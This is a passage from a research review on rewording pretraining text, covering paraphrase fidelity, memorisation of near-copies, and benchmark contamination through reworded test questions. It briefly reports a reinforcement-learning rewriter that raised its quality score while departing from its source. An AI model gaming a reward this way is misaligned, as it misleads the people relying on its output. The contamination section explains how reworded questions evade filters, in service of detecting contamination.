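Maini and colleagues checked fidelity with embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar content close together. Their rewordings were closer to their sources than the two halves of a single web page were to each other, which they took as a sign that the rewriter had kept the meaning without adding information. Schuhmann and colleagues show why such a check is weak. With a different embedding model, an abstract with its words in random order scored 0.89 for similarity to the original, where an exact copy scores 1. A knowledge unit, which is an orderly list of facts, scored 0.82. If scrambled words can score higher than a list of facts, a changed date is unlikely to show up in the score.

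Yu and Xiong instead trained their rewriter by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores each attempt and adjusts the model towards higher scores. The score was

reward = 3 × (gain in quality rating) + (1 if the meaning is similar enough) + (1 if the format is the same) + (1 if the length is at most 1.25 times the source's)

When they removed the last three terms, the quality rating rose quickly to a high level, but similarity to the source fell sharply. A rewriter can evidently get a high rating for writing quality with text that departs from the source.

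Even the full reward does not check individual facts, and one of Yu and Xiong's examples shows the result. The source is a web page with five facts about Gallipoli, the Turkish peninsula that Allied forces attacked in 1915. It lists "deaths" of 43,000 British and 15,000 French soldiers, among others. The trained rewriter called the same numbers "casualties", a word that normally includes the wounded. It also wrote that the Allies withdrew "despite initial advances", which the page does not mention. Yu and Xiong present this rewrite as strictly faithful, and it is more faithful than the alternatives. The version trained without the faithfulness terms wrote that the operation started on 19 May 1915, but the page gives only the year, and the landings began on 25 April.

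Checking the rewording for each key point in the source would miss the invented date, because the date has no counterpart in the source. To catch additions, a checker also has to list the claims in the rewording and look for each one in the source.

Good test scores do not show that the rewritten text is accurate either. In a sample of 1,000 rewritten maths problems, one rewriter always supplied both a problem and a solution, while another, SmolLM2, gave complete solutions only 68 per cent of the time. Models trained on SmolLM2's output nevertheless scored higher. Niklaus and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of that output. In a larger sample, 7,619 of the first rewriter's 10,000 outputs opened with the same word, whereas SmolLM2 produced 1,897 different openings. They call the first rewriter's repetitiveness "template collapse". It is also a problem for developers worried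 about memorisation, because it replaces many authors' phrasing with one phrasing that the model is trained on millions of times. Repeating a single rewording does not solve the problem either, because models come to favour that wording instead, as they did in *Hubble*.

Rewriting also takes computing time. Maini and colleagues estimate that generating 85 billion tokens takes about 25,000 GPU-hours, more than they needed to train a 1.3-billion-parameter model and nearly as much as they estimate for a 13-billion-parameter one. Rewriting now takes much less time per token. Generating FinePhrase's 486 billion tokens took about 14,700 GPU-hours on newer chips.

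### Knowledge that was never in the source

When a rewriter's additions are true, they are harder to notice than false ones and can do more damage to an evaluation. Suppose an evaluator trains one model on a gazetteer that lists bridges but not the rivers they cross, and another on a reworded version, then tests both on the bridges. If the rewriter added the correct river for each bridge, the second model can answer questions about rivers that the first cannot. The evaluator would conclude that models learn better from the reworded text, although the extra answers came from the rewriter's own training.

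Some published results suggest that the rewriter adds knowledge of its own. The largest gain in *Rephrasing the Web* was on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. A model trained only on rewordings scored 44.0 per cent, about 10 points more than models trained on the original pages. Maini and colleagues suggest that the rewriter may have corrected misconceptions. If so, the score partly reflects the rewriter's own knowledge, which is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that rewording adds no knowledge. Yu and Xiong likewise think that a rival method did slightly better than theirs on some tests of world knowledge because its 70-billion-parameter rewriter had supplied extra facts.

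This is unlikely to explain most of the benefit of rewording. If it did, larger rewriters should produce better training text because they contain more knowledge, but Niklaus and colleagues found no such trend above 1 billion parameters. With the maths format, a rewriter with 1 billion parameters led to a score of 15.31, and one with 27 billion led to 14.76. However, their score is an average across many skills, and a test of specific facts could be far more sensitive to the rewriter's knowledge.

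An evaluator can limit the problem by dropping the questions that the rewriter can answer without the source, as Kirchenbauer and colleagues did, or by using invented facts. But a rewriter can still make something up, so the evaluator also has to search the reworded text for answers that are not in the source.

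## How much of the original wording survives

A rewriter can keep every fact in a text and most of its phrasing too, because the easiest way to paraphrase a sentence is to change a few words. The result is a near-copy, which differs from the original in some words but shares most of its token sequence. Here is a near-copy of the bridge sentence:

> The Ansley Bridge opened in 1931, after the engineer Ruth Pickard had swapped its timber piers for steel.

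The original has 18 words, and so 15 runs of four consecutive words. Nine of these runs also appear in the near-copy. None appear in the paraphrase that begins "Ruth Pickard, an engineer, swapped the wooden supports", whose longest run in common with the original is "the Ansley Bridge". A developer who wants to remove the original wording needs to know how much this difference affects what a model remembers.

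### How much a near-copy adds

Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) came to this question in *Mosaic Memory* through copyright. An author can hide many copies of a unique passage in a work and later test whether a model has memorised it. But developers often delete repeated passages before training, so the researchers wanted to know whether altered copies would work as well as exact ones.

They had a language model write 100 passages of 100 tokens each and inserted ten versions of each passage into a public-domain book. One of the ten was always the exact original. In the other nine, they replaced a set number of tokens. They then fine-tuned CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, on the books for one epoch and scored each original passage:

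score = loss of the fine-tuned model / loss of a reference model

A low score suggests that the fine-tuned model was trained on the passage, because it predicts the text better than expected for text of that difficulty. The researchers also scored 100 unseen passages, which the model was not trained on, and compared the two groups using the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen training passage scores lower than a randomly chosen unseen one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means that every training passage scores lower than every unseen one. Suppose three training passages score 0.7, 0.8 and 1.0, and three unseen ones score 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2. The training passage has the lower score in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.89.

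| What the model read | AUC |
|---|---|
| Ten exact copies | 0.90 |
| The original and nine versions with 4 tokens replaced | 0.87 |
| The original and nine versions with 32 tokens replaced | 0.68 |
| The original once | 0.59 |

Replacing four tokens in each near-copy hardly weakened the model's memory of the original. Near-copies with about a third of their tokens replaced still strengthened that memory somewhat, compared with a baseline of 0.59. The baseline is 0.59 rather than 0.5 because the model read the original once in every condition.

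A high AUC means that memory of the wording is detectable, which is a much easier standard to meet than recitation. *The mosaic memory of large language models*, a later version of the work, reports both measures for GPT-Neo 1.3B. After ten exact copies, the AUC was 0.96, but when the model continued the passages from their first 50 tokens, its output had an average similarity to the true text of only 0.21, on a scale where 1 is identical. After a single copy, the similarity was 0.12. The paraphrase test in *Hubble* also shows only that a model favours the wording it has read, not that it can reproduce it.

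### Paraphrases and shared runs of tokens

In the later version, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, convert these AUCs into numbers of copies. They train the model on one exact copy, then two, and so on, and find how many exact copies give the same AUC as the original plus nine near-copies. If that number is ν, each near-copy counts for

ρ = (ν − 1) / 9

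of an exact copy. In one run with ten tokens replaced, the near-copies and the original together matched 6.36 exact copies, so each near-copy counted for 5.36/9, or about 0.6. Four models of 1 to 3 billion parameters gave similar results. A near-copy with ten tokens replaced counted for 0.60 to 0.65 of an exact copy, and one with half its tokens replaced still counted for 0.13 to 0.19.

The researchers then asked three chat models to paraphrase the passages and tested the effect on GPT-Neo 1.3B. The middle columns show how much of each 100-token original survived, on average:

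| Paraphrases by | Single tokens shared | Four-token runs shared | Share of an exact copy (ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 37 | 8 | 0.13 |
| Mistral 7B | 56 | 16 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 73 | 29 | 0.34 |

The more of the original's token sequence a paraphrase kept, the more it strengthened memory of the original. All three sets were meant to preserve the meaning, so meaning alone cannot explain the differences. Versions with 15 tokens replaced at random, which often made nonsense of the passage, counted for 0.43 of an exact copy, more than any of the paraphrases. Meaning may still have had a small effect, since replacing ten tokens with plausible words rather than random ones raised ρ from 0.54 to 0.65. Shilov and colleagues conclude that this kind of memory depends mainly on shared tokens, but note that meaning might matter more in larger models trained from scratch.

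GPT-4o, the most capable of the three rewriters, changed the text least. It may therefore be the best choice for avoiding errors but the worst for removing the original wording. Yu and Xiong's reward for their rewriter has the same weakness, because it doesn't favour different wording.

Reordering the text reduces memorisation, but not enough by itself. When the researchers shuffled pieces of a passage so that a tenth of its token pairs swapped order, ρ fell to about 0.53, although every token remained. But when they cut passages into 20-token pieces and scattered them separately through the training data, ρ was still 0.48. Moving whole sentences around without rewording them would therefore leave much of the memorisation intact. In Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, combining new wording with new order also did most to make facts usable, so reducing memorisation and making facts usable call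 for the same kind of rewriting.

By these figures, training on one original and nine GPT-4o paraphrases makes the model's memory of the original about as strong as training on four exact copies (1 + 9 × 0.34). With paraphrases from Llama 3 8B, the equivalent is about two copies. The effect of leaving out the original is less certain, because every set in these experiments included it. The safest reading is that a thorough rewording has to break up nearly all the runs of several tokens it shares with the original, apart from names, dates and fixed terms. Swapping synonyms into the original sentences falls well short of that. No experiment has established a level of overlap below which the model retains none of the original wording.

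### Copies elsewhere in the corpus

Even a perfect rewording of a document doesn't change any copies on other pages, and a search for exact copies finds only some of them. If a travel site repeats the bridge sentence but mistypes the year as 1932, the search will miss it.

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, measured what exact deletion achieves:

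1. They trained a model from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages.
2. They gave it the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded each case in which it wrote the next 25 exactly. A model with 1.6 billion parameters did this for about 152,000 sequences.
3. They deleted every exact occurrence of those 50-token sequences from the training data.
4. They trained a new model from scratch on what was left and repeated the test.

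The new model still completed up to about 40 per cent of the deleted sequences. The researchers searched the original training data for text similar to a random sample of these, and found near-copies of every one.

They also tried stricter deletion, removing any stretch of training text that shared a five-token run with a target sequence. The completion rate fell to about 1 per cent. The sequences the model still completed after exact deletion had included famous quotations, but after strict deletion they were mostly patterns that a model could continue without having read them, such as counting in Roman numerals.

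This is the closest thing to evidence that thoroughly rewording a whole corpus would end verbatim recall. If no training text shares five consecutive tokens with a passage, the model can hardly ever complete the passage exactly. However, the filter is harsher than rewording because it removes the content as well as the phrasing, and it must also remove much unrelated text that happens to share a common phrase. A reworded corpus would still contain the facts, which could help a model guess some of the original words.

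Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated the exact-deletion experiment with a different corpus and found a rate of 74.4 per cent. The kind of text they removed is a likely reason for the difference. They removed sequences that an existing model could complete from 25 tokens, and many of these were software licences or website boilerplate, such as an invitation to explore family history records. An exact-match search treats a licence with "Copyright 2013" in its first line as a different sequence from the same licence dated 2014, so deleting one leaves the other.

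Both experiments started with sequences that a model had already memorised, which tend to have many copies. Neither rate therefore measures how often an ordinary page survives deletion. A page that appears only once may have no near-copies.

For heavily repeated text, near-copies can far outnumber exact ones. Shilov and colleagues studied SlimPajama, a collection of 627 billion tokens from which its developers had already removed near-identical documents. They chose 100 sequences that each appeared about 1,000 times word for word, searched 5 per cent of the collection for similar text and scaled up the counts. On average, each sequence had about 4,000 near-copies within 14 edits and more than 20,000 within 50. One source was a series of Wikipedia articles on French communes, which share a template and differ only in the name and a few details.

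### Altered but recognisable text

The prefix completion test counts only exact matches, so it can miss wording that survives with slight changes. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, repeated an earlier completion experiment with a looser rule. They counted a continuation as memorised if it scored above 0.75 against the true one on BLEU, a measure based on the short runs of words that two texts share. In the worst case, this doubled the number of passages counted as memorised. The models had changed details such as spelling, punctuation or spacing, but a reader would still see the same text.

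Ippolito and colleagues warn that the looser rule may count some passages as copies that a human judge would not, and miss others that a judge would count. The looser rule also needs matched controls, as exact completion does.

An exact test can miss how much of the original wording survives when a model is trained on reworded text. Suppose a developer trains a model on the near-copy in which Pickard "had swapped its timber piers for steel". If the model reproduces that sentence, it fails an exact test on the original, and the tester would report that rewording had removed the original wording, although 16 of the 18 words were reproduced in the right order. Someone testing a model trained on reworded text should therefore report a similarity score alongside the exact completion rate, and compare the model's output with the rewordings as well as the originals.

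### Books in released models

Some released models trained largely on synthetic text and others did not, so comparing them is a tempting shortcut. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models on random passages from Books3, a torrented collection of nearly 200,000 books. For each model, they drew three samples of 40,000 passages, each passage consisting of a 50-token prefix and a 50-token ending. A passage counted as extracted if the model had at least a one-in-1,000 chance of writing the exact ending. This threshold is cautious, far above those that the matched comparison later gave for single books.

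The highest rate was about 0.6 per cent, for Llama 3.1 70B, and the lowest was under 0.2 per cent, for Phi 4, a Microsoft model trained mainly on synthetic data. This comparison does not establish that synthetic text prevented memorisation.

Size explains only part of the difference in memorisation between Llama 3.1 70B and Phi 4. Larger models generally memorise more, and Llama 3.1 70B has five times as many parameters as Phi 4 (14 billion). But Phi 4's rate was close to those of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

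The more serious problem is that the two models trained on different books. Llama 3.1's training data included Books3. Phi 4's developers left out whole copyrighted books, so the model had no original to memorise for most of these passages. Calling Phi 4's training data "synthetic" also does not mean that it contained reworded versions of the books. One would expect a low rate from any model that had not trained on the books, whatever else it trained on.

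The few passages that Phi 4 did complete came from other sources. In Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, it could produce text in only four small areas, including a passage from the King James Bible and a quotation from Barack Obama's speech to the 2004 Democratic convention. Both appear on many websites, so leaving the book out of the corpus does not remove them.

Other training choices can also change the results greatly. With 50-token prefixes, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues could extract about 49 per cent of *The Alchemist* from Llama 3.1 70B, but only 4 per cent from DeepSeek v1 67B and 6 per cent from Qwen 2.5 72B, which are similar in size. DeepSeek and Qwen may have been trained on less of the book, or on fewer copies of it, but their developers have not disclosed enough to tell. Within the Llama family, newer versions usually memorised more of a given book than older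 ones of about the same size. Comparing two released models therefore cannot isolate the effect of any one choice, including rewording.

Average rates are also a poor guide to single works. Llama 3.1 70B has memorised nearly all of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and the first Harry Potter book. Passages that it had at least a 1 per cent chance of completing covered 91 per cent of the Harry Potter text, but only 0.4 per cent of Richard Kadrey's fantasy novel *Sandman Slim*. A reworded corpus with a low average could still contain a few works that the model can reproduce, perhaps because fans have quoted them widely online.

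### Other ways to reduce recitation

The usual first step is deduplication, which deletes repeated text before training. It is simple and adds no errors because it rewrites nothing. But a common version removes only exact repeats of 50 tokens or more. Shilov and colleagues estimate that this would still leave an average of 2,500 near-copies within 20 edits of each heavily repeated sequence they studied in SlimPajama. Matching on 20 tokens would catch more of them, but could also delete useful text and leave gaps in the middle of documents. Deduplication also keeps at least one copy of each passage in its author's words, which a good rewording would replace.

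Another approach is to change the model after pretraining. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025), in *ParaPO*, use paraphrases for this. They gave Llama 3.1 8B the openings of a million web documents and kept the 16,000 passages that it continued most faithfully. A larger model paraphrased each passage. They then trained the first model to prefer the paraphrase to the original, using the loss

loss = −log σ(β × [rise in log p(paraphrase) − rise in log p(original)])

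where each rise is relative to the model before this training, σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a scaling factor. The loss falls when the paraphrase becomes more probable or the original becomes less so.

The researchers compared this with ordinary next-token training on the same kind of paraphrases and with unlearning, which trains a model to stop producing particular texts, here the book passages used in the test. The first two columns give the share of passages for which the model's output recovered more than half of the true continuation. For the third column, the model had to produce the opening of a public-domain book or poem from its title.

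| Model | Book passages | Web passages | Quotations on request | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.6% | 33.4% | 26.5% | 64.0% |
| After training on paraphrases | 11.8% | 31.9% | 20.0% | 63.9% |
| After unlearning the book passages | 0.0% | 28.3% | 17.0% | 64.0% |
| After ParaPO | 1.6% | 21.6% | 1.5% | 61.2% |

ParaPO cut recitation of book passages by about 90 per cent, although none of the test passages were in its training set. The model could then produce hardly any of the quotations, a serious drawback for anyone who wants it to quote accurately. It also lost almost three points on MMLU. Unlearning eliminated recitation of the books it targeted but had much less effect on web text.

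Pretraining had already included the originals, and plain training on paraphrases afterwards did little to remove the original wording from the model. Next-token training raises the probability of the new wording without directly lowering that of the old, while ParaPO's loss does both. A developer who wants to keep a model from memorising a text should therefore reword it before the model is first trained on it.

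ParaPO seems to suppress memorised text rather than erase it. In a variant for chat models, Chen and colleagues trained the model to follow an instruction that either allows or forbids copying. When copying was allowed, the model recalled 27.5 per cent of the quotations, compared with 28.0 per cent before the training. When copying was forbidden, recitation of web passages fell from 19.9 to 7.6 per cent. The same parameters produced both results, so the wording was still stored. Further training can also bring back suppressed recall, according to *Large Language Models Memorise Their Training Data*, a blog post about research on copyrighted books.

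Ordinary chat training can unintentionally have a similar effect. In the same experiments, standard instruction fine-tuning reduced Llama 3.1 8B's recitation of book passages to 1.8 per cent, almost as low as with ParaPO. A chat model that rarely recites its training text may therefore have memorised as much of it as its base model. Testers have to examine the base model to find out what rewording did in pretraining.

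### A direct test of rewording

No published study appears to have pretrained a model on a corpus whose original texts were replaced with rewordings, then measured both how much of the original wording the model can reproduce and how much of the content it has learned. Niklaus and colleagues trained models on rewordings without the originals, but reported benchmark scores, not how much of the original wording the models could reproduce. Chang and colleagues and the *Hubble* team replaced repeated copies with paraphrases during pretraining, but they used small sets of invented texts and tested phrases and personal details rather than the completion of whole passages.

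One training run could supply the missing comparison. A developer would choose a few thousand documents, train on the originals of a random half and rewordings of the other half, and give both halves the same number of tokens. The developer would then test the finished base model on every document, first by having it complete passages from the original, with both exact and similarity scores, and then by having it answer freshly worded questions about the facts. If rewording works as hoped, the model would do much worse on the first test for the reworded half and at least as well on the second. A third group of documents, left out of training in any form, would show how much of either score comes from guessing.

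The developer would also have to search the rest of the corpus for near-copies before assigning the documents, because any that remained would make the experiment understate the effect of rewording.

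## When reworded test questions enter the training data

The case for rewording assumes that the test questions are not in the training text. Suppose a quiz website asks in what year traffic could first cross the Ansley Bridge, and gives the answer. A developer who rewords the whole corpus will reword that page too, perhaps as "When did the Ansley Bridge first carry traffic? 1931." A model trained on this version has in effect been trained on the test question, so its right answer is poor evidence that it learned anything from the gazetteer. A search for the question's wording would have found the original page but misses the reworded one, so the score looks sound even though contamination has inflated it.

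The most damaging objection to the argument that rewording makes a right answer better evidence of generalisation is that the training data may include reworded test questions. Rewording removes verbatim recall as a reason to distrust the score, but it also makes test questions in the training data harder to detect.

### How a filter misses a reworded question

Developers usually look for contamination with an n-gram filter, which flags any training text that shares a run of n consecutive words or tokens with the test. According to *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), GPT-3's developers counted a shared run of 13 as contamination, and GPT-4's developers counted a shared string of 50 characters.

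Changing one word in every 13 is enough to evade a filter that looks for shared 13-word runs, because each changed word breaks every run that includes it. Yang and colleagues give an example from GSM-8K, a set of mathematical word problems, in which a woman's ducks "lay 16 eggs per day" in the original and "produce 16 eggs each day" in the reworded version. The numbers and the answer stay the same, but the longest run the two versions share is four words. A translation shares almost nothing with the original except names and numbers.

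Searching for shorter runs of matching words would catch more paraphrases but also flag more text that doesn't contain test questions. Even a filter that looks for ten matching words in a row can match two different algebra questions because both offer options such as "True, True" and "False, False".

To measure the damage, Yang and colleagues had a strong language model reword every question in a test, trying again whenever a filter still recognised the result. They fine-tuned models on the reworded questions and then tested them on the originals:

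| Test | Model | Before | After training on the reworded test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama 2 13B | 54.8% | 85.9% |
| GSM-8K | Llama 2 13B | 28.7% | 95.3% |
| HumanEval (programming) | CodeLlama 13B | 36.0% | 81.1% |

A model trained on a Chinese translation of MMLU scored 80.9 per cent on the English original. LMSYS's blog post *Catch me if you can!* presented these results as a mock breakthrough in which a small model had matched GPT-4 and passed OpenAI's contamination check.

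The experiment is a worst case. For MMLU, the models were fine-tuned on the reworded questions 16 times, far more exposure than a stray web page would provide. *Hubble*'s models, whose pretraining data included a few paraphrased MMLU questions, still scored at chance on the originals. The fine-tuning experiment shows that a clean result from an n-gram filter cannot rule out even heavy contamination.

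Yang and colleagues propose a two-step check. A program first uses embeddings to find the training texts closest in content to each test question, and a strong language model then judges whether any of them is the same question reworded. Embeddings alone are not enough because the similarity cutoff that separates paraphrases from unrelated questions in algebra does not work for sociology. On pairs of questions from three MMLU subjects, a ten-word filter caught none of the paraphrases or translations, while the two-step check caught nearly all.

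When the researchers ran this check on real training sets, they found reworded versions of 21 of HumanEval's 164 problems in CodeAlpaca, a collection that an OpenAI model had generated. A model used to reword a corpus may likewise add test questions from its own training, just as it may add facts. Filtering the source before rewording, while the original phrasing is still there, catches copies on web pages but not questions that the rewriting model adds, so the developer also has to check the reworded text for passages that match test questions in meaning.

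### A search of one model's training data

Spiesberger and colleagues ran a larger search of this kind. The abstract of one version of their paper, *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026), reports that the most realistic experiment raised scores on held-out questions by 13 to 19 points. The latest version, which returns to the earlier title *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, puts the rise at 10 to 11 points. The figures below come from that version.

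The researchers chose Olmo 3, a model with public training data, and worked in three steps:

1. They computed embeddings for a 1 per cent sample of the pretraining data and all of the post-training data, about 260 gigabytes of text.
2. For each test problem, they picked out the training texts with the most similar embeddings, up to 100 from each of five datasets.
3. A language model judged whether each text was a semantic duplicate of the problem, and a stronger model checked the ones it accepted.

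They found at least one semantic duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a test of elementary Python programming, and for 75.9 per cent of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming tasks. When they looked only at the closest match to each problem, the CodeForces figure fell to 28.4 per cent. Yang and colleagues checked only the closest match in some of their searches, so they probably missed many duplicates.

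Spiesberger and colleagues call their figures lower bounds because they searched only a small part of the pretraining data and their judge missed up to 30 per cent of one kind of duplicate. That claim is safe for MBPP, where about 40 per cent of the close matches they sampled were duplicates. It is less safe for CodeForces, where each problem has only a few duplicates among hundreds of candidates and one false positive is enough to count the problem as contaminated. The second check reduces this risk but does not remove it.

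The definition also matters. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training text as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve its problem would be enough to solve the test problem, which covers much more than rewording. They sorted a sample of the pairs by type:

| Relationship to the test problem | MBPP | CodeForces |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly word for word | 2.2% | 15.3% |
| Paraphrase in the same language | 19.3% | 9.9% |
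| More general problem | 22.6% | 8.0% |
| Different problem, same algorithm | 42.9% | 63.2% |
| Other, including translations | 13.0% | 3.5% |

One MBPP problem is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any stretch of a binary string. Its duplicate is a standard exercise, finding the largest sum of neighbouring numbers in a list. A human programmer would get credit for noticing that the two have the same solution. Other MBPP problems are to find the volume of a sphere or the even numbers in a list, and a programming corpus without them would be hard to assemble. The 100 per cent figure therefore reflects both how elementary the test is and how much of it has leaked.

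Standard filters removed very few of these pairs. The best single method caught 6.5 per cent of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.3 per cent of the MBPP ones, and all the methods combined caught 10.9 and 0.6 per cent. Yet developers report using these methods. In nine model reports, from GPT-3 to Claude Opus 4.5, every method named matched strings of text. Only the Gemini 2.5 report mentioned a check on meaning, and it gave no details.

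A cheaper check may be possible. Spiesberger and colleagues trained a 20-billion-parameter open model on their judge's labels for CodeForces. On new pairs, it found 84 per cent of the duplicates, and 97 per cent of the pairs it flagged were labelled as duplicates.

### Training on half of a test

Finding duplicates does not show that they raise scores, so Spiesberger and colleagues tested whether they do. They split three tests in half and fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B on either exact copies or generated semantic duplicates of the questions in one half. They then tested the model on the original questions from both halves, and on a related test as a control.

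Besides MBPP, they used MuSR, which here means long murder mysteries with two suspects, and ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles in which the solver fills in a grid from clues. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Test | Training text | Seen half | Unseen half | Related test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | Exact copies | +16.6 | +2.4 | −6.1 |
| MBPP | Semantic duplicates | +8.7 | +7.2 | +11.7 |
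| MuSR | Exact copies | +21.9 | +21.3 | −0.6 |
| MuSR | Semantic duplicates (most altered) | +21.5 | +21.9 | +1.5 |
| ZebraLogic | Exact copies | +11.5 | +6.5 | −0.6 |
| ZebraLogic | Semantic duplicates (paraphrases) | +2.3 | −0.7 | −0.8 |

On MBPP, exact copies helped mainly with the problems the model had seen, as one would expect from memorisation. Semantic duplicates helped less with those problems, but they helped almost as much with unseen problems as with seen ones. This fits the result from Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, where varied text gave the model knowledge it could use elsewhere. However, the two kinds of training differ by only 4.8 points on the unseen half, and the standard error of that difference is about as large if the two scores are independent.

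On MuSR, both kinds of training text worked equally well on both halves. On ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates hardly helped, and the most heavily altered ones, with new categories, shuffled clues and new wording, lowered accuracy by more than 8 points. Spiesberger and colleagues suspect that these were too different from the original puzzles. The ZebraLogic results are hard to interpret in any case, because Olmo 3's training data already contained exact copies of at least 49.5 per cent of the test. Olmo 3's developers have since corrected the error.

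In a second experiment, the researchers tried to imitate a natural level of contamination. They fine-tuned three base models on 10,000 ordinary examples, then repeated the run with 500 of the examples replaced by four semantic duplicates, or four exact copies, of each of 125 MuSR questions. After ten epochs, the scores on the seen and unseen halves were:

| Model | No duplicates (seen / unseen) | Semantic duplicates (seen / unseen) | Exact copies (seen / unseen) |
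|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 52.5% / 51.0% | 69.4% / 62.4% | 75.5% / 51.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 60.4% / 59.0% | 73.6% / 68.9% | 99.2% / 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 62.3% / 63.3% | 77.6% / 74.7% | 100.0% / 75.0% |

An evaluator who suspects contamination might compare a model's score on the published questions with its score on new ones of the same kind. This comparison reveals training on exact copies, after which Qwen3 scored 34 points higher on the half of the questions it had seen than on the other half. After training on semantic duplicates, the gap was only 5 points, although contamination had raised both scores by at least 10 points. Both the filter before training and a common check after it can therefore miss reworded questions.

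The amount of contamination was only partly realistic. The rate of four duplicates per 10,000 examples came from MBPP, but the researchers found no duplicates of MuSR in the Olmo data they searched. Because they duplicated 125 questions at that rate, murder mysteries made up 5 per cent of the training examples. Part of the effect on Olmo 3 also came from a drop in the uncontaminated run's score on the unseen half, from 57.4 per cent at the fifth epoch to 51.0 per cent at the tenth.

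### A fault in the test or real learning?

Spiesberger and colleagues call generalisation "shallow" when training on duplicates of some test questions raises a model's score on other questions from the same test but not on related tests. In this report's terms, the model generalises to new items but not to a new task.

MuSR fits this description best. The evidence that the gains were limited to MuSR is weak, though, because Olmo 3 scored only 28 per cent on the related test, a set of detective puzzles where guessing would score about 24. A test that is too hard for a model cannot show a modest improvement. The control for ZebraLogic was a set of science questions, which have little to do with logic grids.

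MBPP is an exception to this pattern. After training on its semantic duplicates, the model improved more on HumanEval, a related test, than on the unseen half of MBPP. Spiesberger and colleagues suggested in the earlier version of their paper that the duplicates were varied enough to require some generalisation. The model may also have learned from Claude Opus 4.5, which wrote the new solutions with a comment above each line. On MuSR, training on worked answers from Opus led to scores of about 86 per cent, compared with about 82 per cent for answers from GPT-4.1 mini, a weaker model. The fine-tuned models were evidently learning a method as well as a set of answers.

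There is a good case for calling this real learning, because the seen half is just a set of practice questions for the unseen half. Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024) also separate this kind of learning from contamination in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*. They define contamination as any leak that points to the right answer for at least one test item, including a leak through a paraphrase. They call skill that a model picks up from other examples of the task "prior task understanding" and do not count it as contamination.

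Their experiments show how much such practice can help. They continued pretraining GPT-2 Large on either the test items or an equal number of fresh items from the same dataset, then fine-tuned it on a separate training set. In summarisation, the fresh items usually helped about as much as the test items. GPT-2 is an old, small model, and a larger one might have memorised more of the test items.

The argument for calling this a fault is that it can make test scores misleading. Developers report MuSR scores as evidence that a model can reason through a long story in several steps. Hardly anyone needs a model to solve machine-written murder mysteries, and a model that has practised this one type of mystery can raise its score without getting better at anything else. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge that developers may simply aim to include every common task in the training data. They answer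 that developers should then say so, and that interpolating between practised examples may not be equivalent to handling unfamiliar problems.

The two sides mostly disagree about what the score should measure. A gain on unseen MBPP problems is good evidence that a model has become better at writing short Python functions. It is evidence of better reasoning in general only if scores also rise on tests unlike the training data. There is much less to argue about on the seen half. The model was trained on those questions, so if it retains any memory of the answers, its score overstates how well it would do on new ones.

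Yang and colleagues found a GSM-8K training problem that differs from a test problem only in its names and numbers. They leave open whether this counts as contamination. A model could solve the test problem by memorising the steps of the solution and inserting new figures, which is a narrow kind of skill.

### Copies of a mathematics test in pretraining

The experiments so far used fine-tuning. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) instead added exact copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems with written solutions, to pretraining data. A single corpus contained up to 3,162 copies. They trained new models of 34 million to 344 million parameters, keeping the total number of training tokens fixed for each size. One copy of the test was about 1.4 million tokens, or 0.02 per cent of the largest model's training data.

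To judge the effect on loss, they fitted a curve for each number of copies:

loss on the test = E + K × (training compute)^(−α)

As compute grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and leaves E, the lowest loss a model could reach on that kind of corpus with unlimited compute. Without contamination, E was 3.594. Almost every model that trained on even one copy of the test had a lower loss than that, so by this measure a single copy lowered the loss more than any amount of extra training on clean text would. With 316 copies, E fell to 0.035. The 3.594 figure is extrapolated from five very small models, so the true limit for clean text could be a good deal lower.

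Although the loss fell, the models' scores stayed near those of uncontaminated models with ten copies or fewer, and rose sharply only at around 100 copies. *Hubble* found the same order, with probabilities changing well before exact completion did.

The models got their high scores by reciting memorised solutions. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the models scored at or near zero, even after training on 316 copies of the originals. That result may not carry over to larger models. A 344-million-parameter model can do almost no competition mathematics, so it has little ability to turn a memorised solution into a method. By contrast, after training on reworded GSM-8K problems, Yang and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter model answered the original ones.

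Long solutions were much harder to recite than short ones. For most of the models, the loss on the token at position t of a memorised solution followed a simple curve:

loss at token t ≈ b + A × t^(−α)

The model becomes surer as it goes along, but b is an uncertainty that never goes away. The chance of reciting all T tokens comes from adding up these losses:

P(T) ≈ exp[−b(T − 1) − A(T^(1−α) − 1)/(1 − α)]

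If b is 0.01, that term alone limits the chance of reciting a 400-token solution to 2 per cent. With enough copies, b falls almost to zero. If α is also greater than 1, the model's uncertainty falls faster than errors can accumulate, so the chance of reciting a whole solution levels off above zero as solutions get longer.

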